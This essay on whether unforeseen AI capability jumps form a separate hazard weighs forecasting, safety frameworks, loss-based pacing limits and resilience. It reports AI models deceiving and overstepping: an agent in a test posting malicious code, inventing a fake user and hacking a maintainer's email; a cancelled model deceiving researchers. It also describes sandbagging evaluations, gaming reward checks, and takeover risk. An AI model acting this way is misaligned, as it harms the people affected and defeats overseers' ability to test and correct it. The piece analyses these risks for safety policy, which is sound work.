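A real incident comes close to this case. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano described it in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email. By 2026, few specialists would have been amazed that a model could write code, send persuasive messages or break into an account. The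 problem was that the agent used these skills against people in its way.

Finally, suppose the system is aligned but nobody knows what it can do. A hospital has published thousands of medical records without names, and a student asks a model to compare them with other public data. It turns out that the model can identify nearly every patient. If it is well designed, it withholds the names and warns the student. But other models may soon be able to do the same, so the hospital must still withdraw its records, and researchers lose data they relied on.

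A model's good intentions protect people less well when the harm comes from thousands of requests together. For example, an aligned model has no reason to refuse to help with any single appeal to a tribunal, even if thousands of appeals together cause harm. Defining an aligned system as one that foresees every consequence of its work and always acts for the best removes surprise by assuming that the system knows everything.

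The tribunal and hospital cases show that surprise can do harm when the other problems are absent, but both harms are recoverable. It is much harder to think of a catastrophe caused by surprise alone.

### Harm without a villain

Long before anyone proposed surprise as a category of risk, researchers had noticed that harm can occur without anyone being to blame. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They propose also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that push even competent, well-intentioned people towards dangerous choices.

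Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, so better vision wouldn't have saved the pedestrian. They worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

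Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who triggered the avalanche. Their test is whether the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. The tribunal case easily meets this test. If one claimant had not appealed, 29,999 appeals would have remained, and a rival might have released a similar model within a few months even if the developer had held back its own.

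Surprise may already count as a structural risk, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe include greater uncertainty and misunderstanding among the structural effects to look for. But structural danger doesn't require surprise. Some historians think Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The general staffs knew these timetables well. Surprise can also occur without bad incentives, since a company with no rivals and no deadline could still be surprised by a model it trained.

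A race between AI companies can lead them to test less, which produces more capability surprises, and each surprise can make the race seem more urgent.

Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, not a fixed list of risks. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger. Unpredictability may also be a perspective rather than a separate kind of risk. One can ask who knew what the system could do, and when, whether the incident is a cyberattack, an escape from a test or a price crash.

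### Who should have known?

Calling something a surprise can also excuse people who should have seen it coming. A comment under Whittlestone's essay borrows a scale of blame from the law, which fits the tribunal well:

| Legal category | What the developer knew about the flood of appeals |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted to overwhelm the tribunal |
| Oblique intent | It knew this would happen as a side effect |
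| Recklessness | It knew there was a real chance |
| Negligence | It didn't know, but reasonable testing would have told it |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

The surprise was unavoidable only in the last row. In the row above, the developer was surprised because it hadn't tested for the capability, and the obvious remedy is to make developers test. For example, the experts who underestimated existing models' skill in virology were surprised partly because nobody had run the test. The more surprises are due to negligence, the less there is for a separate field to study.

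*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post on the same subject, prompted a disagreement about whether the word "accident" excuses the people responsible. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The term "capability surprise" could easily become a more convenient excuse than "accident" or "structural".

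However, whether the developer was careless or unlucky makes little difference to the tribunal. The tribunal had no way to test the model before release, and its backlog was the same in either case.

### Normal accidents

The best-developed theory of disasters that nobody intends comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening.

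Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

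In this theory, complexity can itself produce unexpected events, even among careful people who all want the same thing. The theory also explains why some surprises do much more damage than others. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, so an unexpected problem in one department mostly causes confusion and extra meetings. The tribunal is loosely coupled too, because an appeal can wait in a queue. The operators of an electricity grid can't ask customers to wait while engineers work out what went wrong. The same unexpected ability could therefore be a nuisance in one place and a disaster in another, which suggests that organisations can limit the damage by adding slack, whatever anyone's motives are.

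Critics doubt that accidents in such systems are unavoidable. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck with remarkably few disasters. The crews train constantly, keep backups for important equipment and people, and expect even the most junior sailor to stop flights on seeing a danger. The accident at Three Mile Island was also less surprising than it seemed. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors asked for new instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island, a failure closer to negligence on the legal scale.

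Perrow's theory also fits AI imperfectly. It is about parts that fail or interact badly, while a capability surprise is about a part that turns out to be more capable than expected, which nuclear engineers don't have to plan for.

### A hazard or a multiplier?

Many people who take unpredictability seriously think it makes other risks worse, rather than being a separate hazard. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They list unpredictability separately, alongside races, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to cooperate, as something that amplifies all three. They argue that if experts keep underestimating AI, safety researchers will always be catching up and governments will plan for slower progress than actually occurs.

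Their evidence includes a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. On the exam MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. A year later the contest's forecasts were too low again, but Steinhardt's own were much better. The results for MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to the middle of the range he expected. His success is hard to reconcile with the idea that every forecast of AI progress has consistently been wrong.

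The multiplier view leads to the serious objection that surprise only increases the damage from some other cause, such as a terrorist or a misaligned system, so the sensible course is to deal with that cause. An unexpected ability, such as designing a virus, harms nobody until a person or an AI system uses it.

But an ability can harm people even if nobody uses it. The hospital had to withdraw its records as soon as it learned that a model could identify the patients, even if no one ever used it to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a much graver example. If AI made it possible to track a country's nuclear submarines, the country's leaders might escalate a crisis for fear of losing them, and the fighting might involve no AI. This is probably the closest example to a catastrophe caused by surprise alone, though the leaders' fear of a rival matters as much as the new ability.

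The objection would also imply that malice and misalignment aren't problems, a conclusion nobody draws. Both depend on capability to cause harm, just as surprise depends on use. A terrorist with no useful weapon harms few people, and a misaligned system that can't do anything harms nobody.

Medicine has a well-known example of causes that multiply each other's effects. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, compared American asbestos workers with other men. The table shows approximate annual lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men.

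| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos work | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos work | 58 | 602 |

The death rate among smokers who worked with asbestos was 602. It would have been 58 if they had never smoked, a fall of 90%, and 123 if they had never worked with asbestos, a fall of 80%. The two percentages add up to 170% because most of these deaths needed both causes. There is therefore no single answer to what share of the deaths was due to asbestos, and Whittlestone says much the same about structural risk.

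Surprise may do some harm alone and far more in combination with other dangers, as asbestos did. Asbestos added 47 deaths per 100,000 among non-smokers, and far more among smokers. For surprise, the tribunal would be an example of the small effect, and a cyberattack using an unforeseen ability would be an example of the large one. Nobody has comparable numbers for AI. But governments were right to regulate asbestos even though smoking was the larger cause, so a problem that multiplies other harms can still be important.

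### Uncertainty without surprise

Bengio and colleagues also leave surprise off their list of risks, which consists of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Instead, they give the unpredictable appearance of new capabilities as one reason those risks are hard to manage. Their account centres on an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may therefore entrench a useless rule, while one that waits may leave people unprotected.

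They developed four scenarios for 2030 with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with passenger aircraft, antibiotics, computer chips and DNA sequencing as the historical parallels. Airliners got faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. They considered all four scenarios plausible, based on evidence published before December 2025. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 does a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. Claude Mythos Preview was already more capable than that by April 2026, so even if progress stopped immediately, AI would be stronger than in that scenario.

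Wide uncertainty is different from surprise, and admitting to it can reduce surprise without making it easier to prepare. Suppose the tribunal gives a probability of 25% to each of four futures, with 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 30,000 appeals a month. Any of these outcomes would carry only two bits of surprise. But if the tribunal hires enough judges for the average of 9,500 appeals, it has too many judges in three of the futures. In the fourth, it has too few to hear 20,500 of the appeals each month, and a backlog builds up.

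A field devoted only to surprise would overlook people who are aware of how little they know. If the field is meant to help them too, "unpredictability" is the better name. Bengio and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios, which is useful however well anyone can forecast.

### Surprise as a symptom of misalignment

Some surprises may come from AI systems that hide what they can do. In another of the Hinton Lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the tester wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A misaligned system could deliberately fail a test for a dangerous ability in order to keep it. The developer would be surprised later, but the surprise would be a result of the misalignment.

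Many known surprises have simpler explanations than a model hiding its abilities. For example, nothing suggests that GPT-3 had been hiding its skill at arithmetic before researchers found a better prompt. Most of the other known causes of surprise would also operate in a perfectly aligned system. If most surprises did come from hidden abilities, work on alignment would deal with them and a separate field would have little to do.

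A capability surprise can also make misalignment harder to find. If a model has the capability to recognise tests and its developer doesn't know this, the developer will trust test results that mean very little. Alignment researchers therefore have their own reasons to study surprises, although they may care less about those that only make a tribunal's work harder.

### A takeover that people predicted

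People who expect AI to take control generally see unpredictability as a secondary problem. In Toronto, Christiano worried mainly that developers reward models for getting high scores rather than for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. MIRI similarly argues that superhuman systems would very probably pursue the wrong goals. Both problems would remain even if forecasts were perfect.

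*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a chance of around 10% within the next year, and Christiano's view that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These are personal judgements, and other experts give far lower figures. But someone who accepts them would learn little about how to survive superintelligence from knowing exactly when it will arrive.

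This kind of takeover would largely have been foreseen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano calls takeover an "AI accident", but in legal terms a developer who had been told of a 10% chance of takeover and carried on would be reckless.

Timing still matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks progress has been faster than even people who expected fast progress had predicted. Christiano warned of "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" leading to irreversible loss of control when joining the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Christiano also told Patel that methods of assessing risk are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to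 go wrong. In this account, the danger comes from wrong goals, and speed and surprise leave people less time to correct them.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that unpredictability is the main hazard of advanced AI is hard to test when the causes of risk multiply one another, because the total can't be divided into a separate share for each cause. A clearer question is which single problem it would help most to remove. For example, would it help more if everyone had perfect forecasts of what each model will be able to do, or models that always pursue the goals people intended?

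Reliable goals look much more valuable than perfect forecasts for preventing a takeover. Forecasts would help only if people used them to stop or slow down, and OpenAI's early warning about its own models didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Forecasts of capabilities would also do little about a gradual loss of influence, because people can watch that happening without them. The choice is less obvious for misuse, since an obedient model may obey a criminal, while a good forecast gives the victims time to prepare. The tribunal would certainly choose the forecasts. The strong claim is therefore plausible for backlogs and some kinds of crime, but the arguments don't support it for the worst outcomes, which are why people call AI an existential danger.

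The weaker claim is that unpredictability deserves work of its own. The four cases support this claim because they include harm that would remain even if every user were honest and every model aligned. The fact that unpredictability has separate causes also supports it. The evidence on remedies is more mixed. Grey and Segerie already recommend preventing accidents by releasing systems in stages, checking their capabilities, using several layers of defence and preparing for "unknown unknowns". Much of the work that a specialist in surprises would want may therefore be done as accident prevention, at least inside AI companies.

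This preparation is less likely to happen elsewhere. An alignment team has no reason to pay for spare judges, and a fraud squad has no reason to ask whether next year's models will be good at writing honest appeals. The tribunal would have to do both itself, on a budget its ministry set for a thousand cases a month.

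## Making jumps smaller and easier to foresee

A ministry that wanted to spare its tribunal a flood of AI-written appeals could try to predict when models will write them well, or press developers to reach that ability more slowly. Both are forms of anticipation, which means predicting a particular danger and acting before it arrives. When anticipation works, it can prevent a lot of damage. In the worked example of the adaptation gap, a year's notice of a four-unit jump cut the damage from 30 unit-months to zero. But every method of anticipation has gaps, and even all of them together will miss some surprises.

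### Predicting an ability before a model has it

The most direct method is to train small models, plot their scores on a task and extend the curve. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues tried a two-step version in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They predicted a large model's loss on a task, then used that loss to predict its score. Their small models used about 1% as much computation as the two large models being predicted. On four multiple-choice tests the predictions came within two percentage points of the actual scores, and on four others they missed by 6.9 points on average.

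Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a tidy curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results and found a close fit in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. If every small model fails at a task, as small versions of GPT-3 did at three-digit sums, researchers have no trend from which to predict how larger models will do.

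Forecasters can also predict performance on one task from performance on related tasks. Apollo Research predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then used that rating to predict its scores on programming, hacking and research tests. In February 2025, it forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. This was reasonably close for a forecast made ten months ahead, as the best published score at the start of 2026 was about 81%.

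A capabilities index can do the same job as the rating. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page, the method can place a model on the scale from any subset of benchmarks, so a tester could use cheap tests to predict the result of an expensive one. But an error in forecasting the index then carries over to the forecast for every benchmark. Suppose forecasters expect the next model to reach 150 on Epoch AI's index, and it reaches 155, about four months of extra progress. By Epoch AI's formula, its expected score is about 69% instead of 59% on WeirdML, and 88% instead of 72% on ARC-AGI. The 2022 expert panel similarly underestimated all four of its measures.

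The inside of the model is a third source of clues. Researchers save copies of a model during training and use a probe, a small separate classifier, to check whether its internal activity contains some piece of information. Probes can mislead, because a model may contain information that it never uses, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore also change the internal activity and observe the effect. In an example from Kendiukhov, they copy the activity of one component from a run about the Eiffel Tower into a run about the Colosseum. If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component helps to retrieve the city.

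These checks could give warning because parts of a mechanism form before the whole. The component of an induction head that finds an earlier token develops first, so someone who knew the mechanism could spot it while it was still forming. But for most abilities, nobody knows the mechanism. Kendiukhov also counts scaling up and automating these methods among the field's main unsolved challenges, so for now they are more a research programme than a way to forecast jumps.

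Reinforcement learning is harder to track than pretraining. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a model's traits more common. The method covers tendencies, including misaligned ones, but not skills. Forecasting when further training would let a model write good legal appeals would require a similar method for skills.

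All these methods only work for abilities that somebody thought to ask about. Researchers can use them to predict when a model will pass a hacking test, but not to foresee an ability nobody had considered, such as identifying patients in anonymous medical records.

### Tests and safety margins

Forecasts miss things, so developers also test models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one demanding kind of test. To judge whether a model would help with a biological weapon, testers might have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

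The results can trigger an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability appears. For example, a company might promise to guard a model's weights more closely and block certain answers if the model gives novices substantial help with a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't get the safeguard working. It also recommends setting the trigger below the danger level, because dangerous abilities could arrive unexpectedly.

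How far below depends on how much a model can improve before the safeguard is ready:

margin = pace of progress × (time between tests + time to build the safeguard)

Building a safeguard can take most of a year. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a rare dated example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. It met the goal in October, seven and a half months later and almost three months early.

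The table assumes that figure, testing every three months, and the old pace of 15.7 points a year on Anthropic's index. Nobody knows where on the index a given danger lies, so the table is useful mainly for comparisons.

| What happens to progress | Margin if work on the safeguard starts after the warning | Margin if the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the old pace | 14 points | 4 points |
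| It also jumps 5 points above trend, as with Mythos Preview | 19 | 9 |
| It runs at 1.9 times the old pace | 26 | 7 |

Building the safeguard beforehand reduces the safety margin companies need far more than testing more often would. A company with a wide margin has to restrict many models that would have done no harm, while a rival with a narrower margin sells its own without restrictions. A company under pressure will be tempted to narrow its margin, and it can always point out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

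The written promises are fairly weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which matter most for surprises. Several companies judged risk relative to competitors, so one careless company could lower the standard for the rest.

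Legislators have started to rely on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but vague commitments, such as a promise to do something "as appropriate", are hard to break. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and issued three revisions between late April and early July 2026. It published marked-up copies, which let outsiders see what changed. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but it makes the policy a poor guide to what the company will do next year.

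Most of these tests were meant to show that a model is *not* dangerous, which they can do only while the model fails them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that if-then commitments give them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises the same concern about companies that justify releases by putting an upper limit on a model's risk, and considers using unsolved research problems as tests. These would be hard to saturate, but when a model fails to solve an open problem, testers learn little about what it can't do, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

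### When the "if" comes too late

A commitment like this protects people only if someone notices the capability before they need the safeguard. Two cases from autumn 2026 turned out very differently.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to make as much progress in a year as it would otherwise have made in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's changing statements. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

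On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until after it happened. On 9 November, it published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but said it wasn't sure. The next day it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

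If the July date is right, the declaration came almost four months late. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's index would have risen by nearly ten points in that time, a larger rise than the jump to Mythos Preview. If July is too early, the policy may have worked as intended, because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Benchmark results lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited to see the trend in finished models would always act late.

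Acting on expectations is difficult because outsiders can't check them. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's public assessment. Even observed progress is hard to measure. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR worked from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. With a range that wide, people could argue for a long time about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two.

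The promised response was also milder than one might expect. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems, and assess alignment more systematically. Its policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

OpenAI's case looks more like a success. In late September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without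 human help, so OpenAI presumably lost something by cancelling the launch.

But the tests caught bad behaviour, not an unexpected skill. They also came after OpenAI had trained the model, while its researchers were running it. That is early enough for dangers that begin with public access, such as a flood of appeals, but it would have been too late for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

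### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pacing is more ambitious because it is meant to slow the gains themselves. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". No company would cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that check a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Then the companies would set the next limit. He also wanted shared rules for evaluating such models to be in place before anyone used the models.

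Pachocki thinks surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, and he expects the next ones at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics model has a loss of 0.76. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI would get from there to Pachocki's range in about five to six months, compared with around three years at the earlier pace. A limit on loss set just above that range would give testers time to prepare for abilities that nobody can yet name.

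Loss has an advantage over training computation, the usual basis for AI rules, because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient method. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's law uses to define a frontier model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that governments were assuming that more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs. Caputo was right that capability could grow in other ways, though the paper's suggestion that pretraining was reaching its limits now seems mistaken.

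Kaplan's first objection to a loss limit also concerns those other routes. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the example that a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore not have prevented most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

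Kaplan also worries that a company might cheat by making its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be a model that gives a probability of e⁻³⁰ to the right token once in every thousand tokens. This raises its average loss by about 0.03, more than the width of Pachocki's window.

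Auditors could read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. Some cases would still be arguable, such as a company that sincerely switched to predicting several tokens at once. Loss figures can also mislead without any deception. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of that difference, and OpenAI staff quickly said that adjusting for it was easy.

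Kaplan's last objection is that a safety rule limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A model rewarded for passing a badly designed check can learn to cheat it. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

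Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would catch gains like o3's, and faking all of them would be harder than faking one. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Kaplan thinks they could support an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company would wait after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI.

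Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the loss limit because an incomplete rule can be amended. They think the main risk, that it would crowd out something better, is smaller than the benefit of having any real standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is less keen and would rather cap computing power directly. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a problem for any pause that ends at a milestone, because companies that can't tell whether they have reached it will be tempted to decide that they have.

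For now, AI companies praise the idea of pacing development, but each is waiting for the others to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's investor filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Models the public never sees

Some new capabilities come as a surprise only because the developer has not told anyone about them. These surprises are simpler to prevent than the others, because developers can report on the models they use internally and governments can require them to. California law already requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use.

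In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk staff have. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of a similar arrangement with OpenAI.

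Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the choice of metrics. The share of research done by AI matters because, as it grows, people may fail to understand what they are building, and may slide from working with AI to following its decisions about what to study. Oversight matters because an agent can hand its work to dozens of others. Computing power is less informative about capability, but outsiders can verify it more easily than almost anything else a company does.

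These figures are closer to a measure of how fast AI is progressing, and a tribunal could not learn from them that models can now write good appeals. A sharp rise in the share of research done by AI would give outsiders reason to expect their forecasts to be too low, some months before new models reached the public. If anyone had been publishing that share, it would also have helped with the July question in Anthropic's own case.

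The company being measured still controls what outsiders learn. Computing power is one of Anthropic's three metrics, but Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals justifies some secrecy, but a regulator could see such details in confidence, as inspectors do in other industries, and publish only whether they gave cause for alarm.

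Reporting also can't reveal what the developer doesn't know. If nobody at a company has tried its model on legal appeals, even an honest report won't include how well the model handles them.

### Does a pause store up a bigger jump?

A limit on models may not limit the research behind them. Lorica reports a concern from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. This would create a capability overhang, and progress might jump when the limit ended.

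Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback. If companies move chips from capability research to safety research, they can move them back. If they agree to wait before using new models, finished models pile up. A limit on loss produces somewhat less overhang than a general cap on capability, because later training can continue. The leap could also come early if someone steals the methods or one company breaks the agreement.

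Extra hardware alone might matter less than extra knowledge. Under the 2020 scaling law, a company that doubled its computing power during a year's pause would lower its loss by about 3%, or roughly 0.026 for a model at 0.76. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling six times that much per year. The law leaves out what more chips would do for reinforcement learning and for testing new ideas, so it probably underestimates the benefit of extra hardware. Methods are also easier to steal than data centres. DeepSeek's rapid step from V3 to R1 gives some idea of how quickly a new method can improve an existing model.

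Pausing can still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. The worked example of the adaptation gap can show when that happens. Without a pause, capability rises by one unforeseen unit a quarter for a year and does 12 unit-months of damage. With a pause, capability doesn't rise for a year, and then all the stored progress arrives at once.

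| Progress stored during the pause | Damage if defenders do nothing meanwhile | If they build one unit of defence | If they build two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units (research continues at full pace) | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 units | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 units | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 3 | 0 | 0 |

People who worry about overhang are right about the case at the top left of the table, where research carries on as before and nobody uses the pause to build defences. In that case, the pause more than doubles the damage. When four units of progress build up, defenders must add at least two units of new defence for the pause to do less damage than steady progress. But if the limit also slows research, so that only two units build up, the pause does less damage than no pause even if defenders add nothing during the year.

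Research would probably slow somewhat, because a company can't test a method at full scale without training the kind of model it has promised not to train. Larsen and colleagues would also limit work on better pretraining methods. That would be much harder to enforce, since a new method can start as an idea in one person's head.

How the limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If developers release the four stored units one per quarter on a published schedule, the damage falls back to 12 or less, and defenders who used the year well would suffer no damage. If someone stole the methods in the ninth month, defenders would have no schedule to plan around. A pause therefore needs better security than ordinary development, because the stored methods become more valuable every month they go unused.

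## Limiting the damage of a jump nobody foresaw

Some surprises will always get past forecasts, tests and pauses, so people also need to be able to cope with dangers they failed to predict. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), called this ability resilience and contrasted it with anticipation. He argued that societies rely too much on anticipation, and that learning and recovering from mistakes usually makes people safer.

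*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains when Wildavsky would still choose anticipation. People must be able to predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise prevention may do more harm than good, and it uses up money that could have paid for a response. In AI, hacking comes closest to meeting both conditions, because models keep getting better at it and engineers know how to repair software. Persuasion meets at most the first, since nobody knows how to protect people from a superhumanly persuasive model. The hospital whose patients a model could identify from anonymous records had no forecast of that ability and no remedy for it.

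In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous threats and rely on variety to handle the rest. For example, a country with several sources of energy can cope if one fails for a reason nobody thought of.

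Short points out that backups help only if they don't fail along with the systems they back up. If a tribunal, a bank and a power company all use software built on the same AI model, one newly discovered way to manipulate that model could disable all three. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up total harm but gives little attention to who suffers it. A tribunal may learn a lot from a six-month backlog, but the harm falls on claimants who can't pay their rent while they wait.

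The case for resilience fails when nobody can recover from the harm. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that people can't use trial and error on a catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so they need foresight and preventive action. But his list of possible catastrophes includes "something unforeseen", which foresight can't prevent. The best preparation for such a catastrophe is probably a measure that could stop many different dangers before they become irreversible, such as the legal power and practical ability to shut down a data centre within an hour. The measure would have to work the first time, and a shutdown might achieve nothing against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

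### Planning without a forecast

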